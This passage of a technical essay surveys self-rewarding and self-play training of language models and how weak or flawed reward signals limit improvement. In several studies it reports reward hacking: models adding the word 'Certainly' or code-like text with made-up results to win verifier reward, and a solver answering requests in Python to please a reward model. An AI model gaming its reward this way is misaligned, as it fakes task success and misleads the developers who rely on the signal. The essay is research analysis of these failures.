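Learned judges for proofs, rubrics and open-ended answers all have the problems Karpathy describes, because each predicts what a careful reader would decide and can be wrong about answers unlike those it trained on. Some of their mistakes are easier to correct than others. If a verifier accepts a false proof, a mathematician can point to the faulty step, and a formal version of the proof would fail in Lean. Developers who suspect that a judge has overrated a joke can only ask more people whether they find it funny.

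## Can a language model supply its own signal?

DeepSeek's proof verifier first learned from mathematicians' scores, but in its last two rounds of training it labelled its own examples. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried a similar idea on ordinary requests in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Their language model scored its own answers and trained on the scores. They argued that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback. A reward model trained on human preferences may share the limits of the people who gave them. Developers also usually freeze the reward model before training the policy, so it can't improve as the policy does.

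The argument that a frozen reward model limits training is stronger than the argument that human ability does. OpenAI's summariser wrote worse summaries when it was optimised too far against a fixed reward model. But training on human preferences had still made it better than the people whose summaries it learned to imitate.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of how to score an answer, keeping only examples whose scores matched human rankings. Each round then had four steps:

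1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5 for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the average becomes the answer's reward.
4. Training makes the highest-scoring answer more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss directly on the policy, so there is no separate reward model.

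| Rounds of self-rewarding | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 1 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 2 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |
| 3 | 23.0% | – | – |

The third round added half as much to the win rate as the second, and Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to run out. GPT-4 judged the answers, and longer answers tend to get higher ratings, so length may explain part of the improvement. But the researchers also preferred answers from later versions of the model when they compared responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each.

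Scoring examples that depended on human rankings raised the model's agreement with people's judgments from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-rewarding then raised it by another 3 percentage points. This measure can't show whether feedback has become superhuman, because a judge that noticed things people miss would sometimes disagree with them and be marked wrong.

The loop did little to improve the model's mathematics. Its score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 on a benchmark marked out of 10. However, its accuracy on a separate set of school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

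### The generation–verification gap

A model can learn from its own scores only if they favour its better answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned this condition into a formal quantity in *Mind the Gap*. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and let s(x, y) be the model's own score for that answer. The scores define a new distribution:

p_new(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × w(s(x, y))

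Here w turns scores into weights. In the simplest case it is 1 for answers the model accepts and 0 for those it rejects. The generation–verification gap is the resulting gain in true quality:

gap = average quality under p_new − average quality under p

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly. When it checks its work, it accepts 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 correct ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are correct, a gap of 24 points over its original accuracy. If it accepted 70% of both kinds, the gap would be zero, no matter how confident the model sounded. In experiments by Song and colleagues, one version of the gap grew steadily with pre-training compute.

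The example also suggests why such loops stall. Suppose that after training, the model always gives the accepted answers, so it is right 64% of the time. If its checking errors are random, a second round with the same error rates would raise accuracy to about 83%. If it always accepts the same mistakes, the second round adds nothing, because every remaining wrong answer has already passed the check. Real judges probably fall somewhere in between. For a loop to keep improving the model, either the judge has to improve or the model has to produce new kinds of answers that the judge can sort into right and wrong.

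### Sharpening and the objection about information

Audrey Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this kind of training sharpening. It makes reliable what the model could already produce occasionally and recognise as good. In their simplest case, an answer's score is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Putting that score into the earlier formula for the ideal RLHF policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

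p(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β at 1, this squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the first rises to 66%. Sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect, so this form of sharpening builds a low temperature into the model. It also fails when the most common answer is wrong.

Audrey Huang and colleagues accept that no new information enters such a loop, since everything it produces depends only on the starting model and some random numbers. The model can still learn, because it can have the information that determines an answer without having the answer. For example, the number 8,051 determines its factors, but a model that can multiply and rarely factorises correctly may need many guesses to find 83 × 97. It can recognise the right answer when it appears by multiplying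 the two numbers. AlphaGo Zero similarly got nothing from outside except the rules of Go.

The objection does hold for facts that a model can't work out. If it has never seen an obscure composer's date of birth, more attempts or more checking won't supply it, and training on its most confident guess will only make the model give that guess more often.

### Models that set their own problems

In Yuan's experiment the prompts still came from outside the loop. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey attempts to remove people from more of the process, and arrange them on a ladder with five levels:

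- **L0:** People judge individual outputs.
- **L1:** Reusable judges, such as reward models, apply human criteria.
- **L2:** Rewards no longer depend on human evaluation.
- **L3:** The system also generates its own tasks or environments.
- **L4:** The policy, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together, which is still an ideal.

A higher level on the ladder means only that people do less during training. Yang and colleagues say that the levels don't measure capability or reliability, and that people may still have supplied the goals, tools and starting data.

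Most attempts at the upper levels use a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which tries to answer them. Training rewards the proposer for problems that the solver sometimes gets right, for much the same reason that a Go program learns most from an equal opponent. But the proposer's problems don't come with correct answers to check the solver's against.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses Python to check a language model's answers to problems that the same model wrote. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input. Python runs the program twice and rejects it if it fails or gives two different outputs. As solver, the model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The proposer's reward is 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise 1 minus the solver's success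 rate, so a problem that the solver gets right one time in ten gives a reward of 0.9.

Training started with a single example, a program that returned its input unchanged. But the model had already learned from large amounts of human-written code, so the "zero" refers only to the reinforcement learning. The training also improved mathematics performance, raising a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average from 23.9% to 39.1%. Its average across coding and mathematics was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. In a test on another 7-billion-parameter model, leaving the proposer untrained lowered performance by only 1.4 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from solving problems whose answers can be checked reliably.

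Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the outside check. Their proposer writes mathematics questions, and a separate solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that match it, the proposer's reward, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is

1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

A question gets a reward of 1 if five of its ten answers match, and 0.2 if nine match. The solver then trains on questions with three to seven matching answers, and gets a reward whenever it gives the most common answer.

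The proposer gets the most reward for questions that split the solver's answers, but the vote is least reliable on those questions. Judged against answers from Google's Gemini, 71% of the votes were right in the first round, but only 42% by the fourth. Part of the decline came from the proposer learning to write harder questions.

Wrong votes can't fully explain why the system eventually got worse. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after its first round, when about 71% of its votes were right, while a 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also makes it less varied and amplifies its biases. Results were worse when one model filled both roles. Only 63% of its first-round votes were right, and its scores peaked in that round.

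Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, applied the idea to open-ended requests, which have no single answer to vote on. An existing reward model from outside the loop scores the solver's replies, and the proposer gets a higher reward when those scores are low. In some runs, training degenerated. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not that helped.

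Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score out of 7 from a frozen copy of the starting model, which rewards the proposer for clear requests and the solver for useful replies. It mattered most when they started from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. That model's win rate against the original rose from 40.9% to 43.1% with the score and fell to 40.0% without it. They say that training with the score could continue "effectively, indefinitely", but they don't report results round by round. The proposer's later requests included one for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one scuba tank, so harder requests weren't always more useful.

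| Study | What decides the solver's reward | Gain over the starting model | When progress stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Python | 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters | The smallest seemed to level off at around 200 steps, while the others kept improving |
| Huang and colleagues | The solver's most common answer | 6.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model | It peaked after three rounds and lost 2.6 points in the fourth |
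| Kuba and colleagues | An outside reward model and the model's own quality score | A 40.6% win rate, where an equal model would get about 33% because of ties | No results by round |

The gains aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models and tests. Some models' mathematics scores rise even with random rewards, so the votes may not have caused all of the early improvement. All of these models were also small and started well below the best systems of their time. The results show that self-play can improve such models, but they provide little evidence about whether it could take a model past human performance. DeepSeek's proof system comes closer to such a case.

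### Filtering the questions

Yang and colleagues list "feedback drift" and "curriculum collapse" among the risks of these systems. The falling accuracy of the votes is an example of feedback becoming less reliable during training. Researchers have mostly tried to fix such problems by changing the reward, but Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, found that the choice of questions allowed into the training data mattered more.

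In one experiment, a model learned to predict the output of Python programs that it wrote itself. In some runs, the reward for a prediction depended on Python's answer. In others, it depended only on agreement among the model's attempts, so if 12 of 16 attempts gave the same answer, each of those 12 earned 12/16. Some runs also used a filter that admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

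The model's accuracy started at about 14%. With the filter on, it reached 71% when the reward was based on Python's answer and 67% when it was based on agreement. With the filter off, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward tested.

Without the filter, the model could easily earn the agreement reward by giving the same answer in every attempt. Within about 200 steps, its attempts agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. Rewarding answers that matched Python's also failed, because the training data filled up with programs whose output depended on incidental details, such as the order in which Python happened to list the items in a set. This made the answer key unreliable.

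To separate the two problems, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language that can't produce ambiguous outputs. Without the filter, models rewarded for true answers stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, but those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% or 18%. So correct rewards do help, provided the questions have definite answers.

The filter probably works because correct traces of a well-defined program all give the same output, while incorrect ones tend to differ, so agreement is a fair guide to the truth. But the filter also provides an outside check because Python has to run each program. Even the agreement-only runs therefore didn't depend entirely on the model. The mathematics questions in the system by Huang and colleagues had no such check. That system's filter was itself based on agreement, which may be one reason the system declined after three rounds.

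When the filter let through 5% of the failed programs, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test questions held up until the filter let through a much larger share, so a developer who watched only the test results would have discovered the problem late.

Two systems from autumn 2026 also tie their questions to something outside the model. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes optimisation problems along with code, and a verification step provides the answers. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to long tasks in software environments. Its proposer explores the environment, then writes a task based on what it managed to do, which gives some assurance that the task is possible.

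### Two hundred rounds with a proof checker

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a self-play loop for much longer than earlier studies had. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 mathematics problems written in Lean, which checked every proof. For each unsolved problem, a proposer wrote a related but simpler one for the solver to practise on.

Earlier systems usually rewarded the proposer only according to how often the solver succeeded. Bailey and colleagues think that this is why they stopped improving, because over a long run the proposer finds problems of the right difficulty that teach nothing useful. They therefore added a third role, the Guide, played by a frozen copy of the same model. It scores each practice problem for its relevance to the unsolved one and for how clearly it is stated. The proposer's reward is

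(1 − solver's success rate) × Guide's score

The first factor is zero for problems the solver never solves and for the easiest 30%. If the solver solves a relevant problem one time in four and the Guide score is 0.8, the reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

Without the Guide, the curriculum collapsed. The proposer eventually produced many more solvable problems, but they were less useful. Over 80% had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Lean could check that every proof was valid, but not whether a theorem was worth proving.

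Freezing the proposer prevented this, but the solver soon mastered every problem the proposer could write. Learning could also stall when the solver's attempts became nearly identical, as they did under one common training method. The solver then solved each problem either every time or never, so the proposer received almost no reward and had no signal to learn from.

The full system made lasting progress. It solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning on the same set never solved. After 200 rounds, it had solved more of the full set than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did in four attempts per problem. That comparison favours the small model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and needed only one of them to succeed.

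The Guide accounts for a modest part of this. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The estimates can shift by about 1.1 points depending on the data used, so the 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the uncertainty. Practising on problems related to the unsolved ones mattered more, since a version that ignored them did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

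People and other models still contributed a good deal. The 3,323 problems came from an existing collection, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had removed those it classified as impossible to prove. The researchers read the proposer's output during a long trial run and rewrote the Guide's instructions whenever they noticed a new kind of bad problem. Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the Guide would have to learn which practice problems help as the solver improves.

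## How much improvement can a weak signal support?

In the long self-play run by Bailey and colleagues, Lean checked every proof exactly. Few tasks have such a reliable checker, so developers often have to train on a weak signal. A weak signal gives better outputs higher scores on average but is an unreliable measure of any particular one. It may contain random errors, come from too few comparisons, or give nearly the same score to everything the policy writes.

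A signal that rewards the wrong thing poses a different problem from a noisy one, even if both are equally accurate. Suppose two judges each pick the better of two summaries 60% of the time, but one makes random mistakes and the other always chooses the longer summary. As with pooled human judgments, collecting more choices averages out only the random mistakes.

### A ceiling on what comparisons can teach

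Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a fixed set of comparisons can improve a policy. They imagine a large stock of possible responses whose true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. The starting policy ignores quality, so its responses are average. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowing their quality, and can move the policy a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point. The average gain in quality is then at most

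σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. If p is 1 and K is large, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.45σ, and 1,000,000 comparisons allow at most 5.39σ. A hundred times as much data raises the limit by about a fifth. Doubling the 4.45σ limit would take about 80 quadrillion comparisons. The limit is lower if few of the responses suit each prompt. With p at 0.01, for example, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.26σ.

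These ceilings are still high compared with human performance. If the policy starts as a perfect copy of people, a response 4.45σ above average beats all but about one in 230,000 human responses. The formula therefore allows a policy trained on a modest number of comparisons to surpass most people, though adding more comparisons of the same kind soon brings very little further improvement.

### Why the ceiling holds

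The K in the formula is the limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point, measured in KL divergence. Under the starting policy, the quality of a response follows a normal distribution. Raising the average by d standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least d²/2, which is achieved by shifting the whole distribution upwards. A limit of K therefore allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations, so a gain of 2σ needs a K of at least 2, and a gain of 4σ needs at least 8. This matches earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which quality at first rose with the square root of the divergence.

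The other term comes from the number of responses the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one gives average quality. Even someone who knew the exact quality of every response in the comparisons could do no better than pick the best relevant one. The best of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula allows for choosing an average response when all the compared ones are worse. This limit holds however the developer uses the comparisons, so designing a better reward model can't raise it.

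Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come fairly close to the ceiling. One way is to take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair. With 10,000 comparisons, this gives a complete ranking of 141 responses, the best of which is on average about 2.6σ above the mean. So when p is 1, the best average result achievable with 10,000 comparisons is between 2.6σ and 4.45σ above the mean.

Random mistakes in the labels largely average out here too, because each of the 141 responses takes part in 140 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues prove that the loss from these mistakes shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows.

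### Testing the formula with reward models

To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of true human preferences. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on different amounts of this data. Each small model then chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the large model scored the choices. For each amount of data, the researchers recorded the highest average score reached with any number of responses to choose from.

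The peak gain rose almost linearly with √(log M). A linear fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation (R²) across the three model sizes, and about 95% to 96% when noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest model, a linear fit in √M explained 80% and one in M only 57%.

For the smallest model, a line in log M, without the square root, explained 99.0% of the variation, and the predicted form explained 99.2%. With noisy labels, the line in log M fit slightly better than the predicted form. The square root's advantage was clearer for the two larger models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The researchers also fitted the height and slope of each line to the results, so the experiment tests the shape of the curve but not the height of the ceiling.

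The theory also assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise from one response to others, which the theory represents only crudely, through p. But in the experiment every test prompt was new, so the entire gain came from generalisation. The bell curve is an approximation too. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

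The researchers used no human judges and did not train a policy. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so the experiment leaves out any problems that arise during reinforcement learning.

### Collecting comparisons on the improved policy

Developers can collect new comparisons as the policy improves rather than rely on a fixed set. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that most RLHF systems collect their comparisons once, from policies that don't change. Aouad and colleagues leave collecting new comparisons during training to future work.

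Their limit on data does not apply here, because it treats every response outside the comparisons as average, and an improved policy writes new responses that are better than the old average. The limit on divergence still holds for any final policy, however the developer trained it. New comparisons therefore can't reduce the KL divergence that a given gain requires, but they can make the reward model reliable further from the starting point, so developers can safely use a larger K.

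In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and policy as new preference labels arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. They expect a million labels to match a billion, but this is an extrapolation. Their method also chose which answers to compare partly by how uncertain the reward model was, so collecting new comparisons during training may not explain all of the reduction in labels.

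If the formula is right, a thousandfold saving in labels corresponds to a much smaller gain in ability. With a fixed set of comparisons and p at 1, going from a million labels to a billion raises the ceiling by only 21%, and going from 20,000 to 200,000 raises it by 10%. Because extra data helps so little, a modestly better method can save a very large number of labels.

There is also evidence that repeated collection stops helping. In simulations that used a reward model as the true judge, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining the reward model reduced over-optimisation from round to round, but improvements began to level off after three rounds. One possible reason is that better answers are harder to compare, as Stiennon's labellers found with summaries. New comparisons can therefore improve the policy beyond the limit of a fixed set, but each round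 may add less information than the last.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, or how often it ranks two outputs correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them, because it raises an output's probability according to how far its score exceeds the average.

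Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the answers perfectly, but the second gives a training signal only one fortieth as strong. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure the spread of the scores with reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean across the policy's own outputs. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the cube root of the variance. The second reward model has 1,600 times less variance, so their lower bound on training time is about 12 times as long.

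They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, some trained on the policy's own outputs and others on outputs from a standard dataset. They first put all the scores on a common scale, and they used a separate reward model to provide the "true" reward. They also made a perfectly accurate but flat reward model by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order.

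| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The flat model improved the policy's true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, an imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward, but with longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

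High variance alone isn't enough either. In a second experiment, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's own scores the most, but the model was inaccurate, so true quality did not rise more than it did with the other reward models. After one pass in the first experiment, the average of variance and accuracy predicted the true gain better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

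A developer can increase the variance by scaling up all the scores, or by dividing them by their spread within each group of attempts, as DeepSeek did. This also magnifies any errors in the scores, so it works best when the small differences are accurate. Low variance isn't a problem in best-of-n, which picks the top-scoring answer however small its lead. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

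Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate terrible answers from decent ones very well but give all decent answers similar scores. If the policy starts out writing both kinds, this reward model can be useful early in training but become a weak signal once the policy writes only decent answers.

### How many wrong verdicts can training tolerate?

A verifier gives only two scores, so its weakness shows up as wrong verdicts. It can accept a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two rates into one number:

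J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

If a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5. Correct answers earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so training still favours correct answers, but only half as strongly as with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues calculate that training would need about twice as many steps. If J is 0, both kinds of answer earn the same average reward and the policy learns nothing. If J is negative, training makes wrong answers more common.

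They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing the results of the unit tests. The model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of test problems before training.

| False acceptances | False rejections | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
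| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

So the model still improved when the verifier rejected 70% of its correct programs, while a slightly negative J destroyed nearly all of its ability. At the same J, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. In theory, every run with a positive J should eventually reach the same accuracy, but these runs were too short to show whether that happens. The prediction no longer holds when developers add a KL penalty, because training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a weaker signal reaches that balance at a lower accuracy.

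Real verifiers often have a J well above zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. On one mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.9. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.5.

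Training also tolerated a lot of random noise in other experiments. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed every test result for some groups of attempts. When they did this to 20% of groups, an 8-billion-parameter model's final score was within about 1 point of its score with perfect tests. At 30% it lost about 2 points, and from 40% it dropped sharply. Some of these differences were smaller than the uncertainty.

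Errors did more damage when they affected individual attempts than when they affected whole groups. With 10% noise, reversing the rewards for whole groups lowered the best score from 90.0% to 89.1%, while reversing them for single attempts lowered it to 86.4%. This is probably because training scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. If all 16 attempts are correct and the verifier rejects all of them, their rewards are still equal, so the group has no effect on training. If it rejects only one, that attempt gets an advantage of −3.87, and training makes a correct answer much less likely.

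Tolerance of noisy rewards also varies between models. In one study described by Gupta and Joshi, a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise, but a Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the more reassuring results may not hold for other models.

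Qwen models also produced a result that J can't explain. Random rewards, for which J is 0, raised one model's score on that benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The model had probably seen many of the problems before, because it could reproduce the rest of the text for more than half of them when given the first 60%. Llama models gained little or got worse with random rewards.

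### Errors that follow a pattern

A signal can favor wrong answers on some questions even when its average error rate is low. If the answer key for a question is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts one particular mistake. J is then negative for that question, though it may be high across the whole dataset.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested such errors by replacing answer keys with a model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. Earlier work had found much smaller losses from keys that were supposed to be all wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of those keys were correct. They also checked 600 examples from a real dataset for turning questions into database queries and found errors in 62% of them. Training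 on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected versions.

Some patterned errors do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied ordinary unit tests that let some wrong programs pass. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but these programs did not become more common during training.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compared different patterns of verifier error on arithmetic problems. False rejections mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

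False acceptances were more dangerous when the policy could learn to cause them. With a perfect verifier, a model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because the model could earn full reward by adding the word to its usual reasoning. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to replace its correct reasoning with code-like text containing made-up results.

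The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one test, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct number. Accepting only answers on one side lowered the initial rate of false acceptances but led to worse results, probably because it trained the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier for every tenth training step, models that would otherwise have levelled off mostly kept improving. But they had to use it for every second step to prevent the collapse.

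## What happens when the signal rewards the wrong thing?

The model that earned full reward by writing "python" instead of doing its arithmetic is an extreme example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. A measure can follow quality closely as long as nobody tries to raise it. Training searches for outputs with high scores, so it finds outputs that the measure overrates as well as good ones.

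Answer length is a common example. In a set of human answers, longer ones may be better on average because people who know more have more to write. A reward model trained on comparisons of those answers will learn to favor length. A policy can then raise its score by making its answers longer without adding any knowledge.

### A reward model in place of people

OpenAI's over-optimised summaries had already shown true quality falling while predicted reward rose. Measuring the effect carefully was expensive because each measurement takes many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion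 parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs.

Next they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded both scores. The true reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point, two formulas described the true reward R well:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

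Here α reflects how fast the true reward rises at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula. The true reward peaks at d = α/2β = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of answers:

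| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1. If the policy began as a perfect copy of people and quality followed a bell curve, a peak gold score of 1 would put its average answer at about the 84th percentile of human answers. A flawed signal can therefore still take a model past most people, but in this example the flaw limits how far, and more optimisation would not raise that limit.

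Few developers would choose from 24 million answers, but reinforcement learning can move a policy far from its starting point with much less computation. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, whereas in reinforcement learning without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning also needed more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the true reward and then to lower it. In its formula, true reward returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n. At equal proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in true reward.

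The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it still predicted the results when they extended the experiment to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, which can't be right.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later and higher. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than guessing. A bigger policy didn't make the problem worse. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly encouraging for Linus Lee's claim, because one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the proxy's mistakes sooner. But the result comes from only two policy sizes, and Gao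 and colleagues warn that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people. The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not any gap between those labels and what people want.

### Why ordinary noise can't bend the curve down

Random error in the reward model is an obvious suspect, but it can't explain the fall. Suppose that the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves. Measured from the average, the expected quality of an answer with a given score is

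score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

An answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better if the error in the score has the same variance as the quality, and 1 point better if the error has three times the variance. The improvement is smaller than the gain in score because selecting for high scores partly selects for errors that raise the score. But a higher score still means a better answer on average, however far the search goes.

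Gao and colleagues think the decline instead happens mainly because optimisation moves the policy towards outputs unlike any the proxy was trained on. A rule such as "longer is better" may hold throughout the training comparisons but fail for answers ten times as long. This explanation also fits their finding that larger proxies had a smaller β, if larger models learn rules that hold more widely.

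Errors can also do unlimited damage if extreme ones are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied heavy-tailed error, in which extreme values become rarer more slowly than in any exponential distribution. Suppose that the starting policy produces answers that the reward model overrates by t points or more with a probability of 1/t². The policy can raise its average reward by 10 points in several ways:

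- It can give answers overrated by 1,000 points 1% of the time, up from one in a million. This requires a KL divergence of about 0.08.
- It can give answers overrated by a million points once in 100,000 tries, up from one in a trillion. This requires a KL divergence of only about 0.00015.

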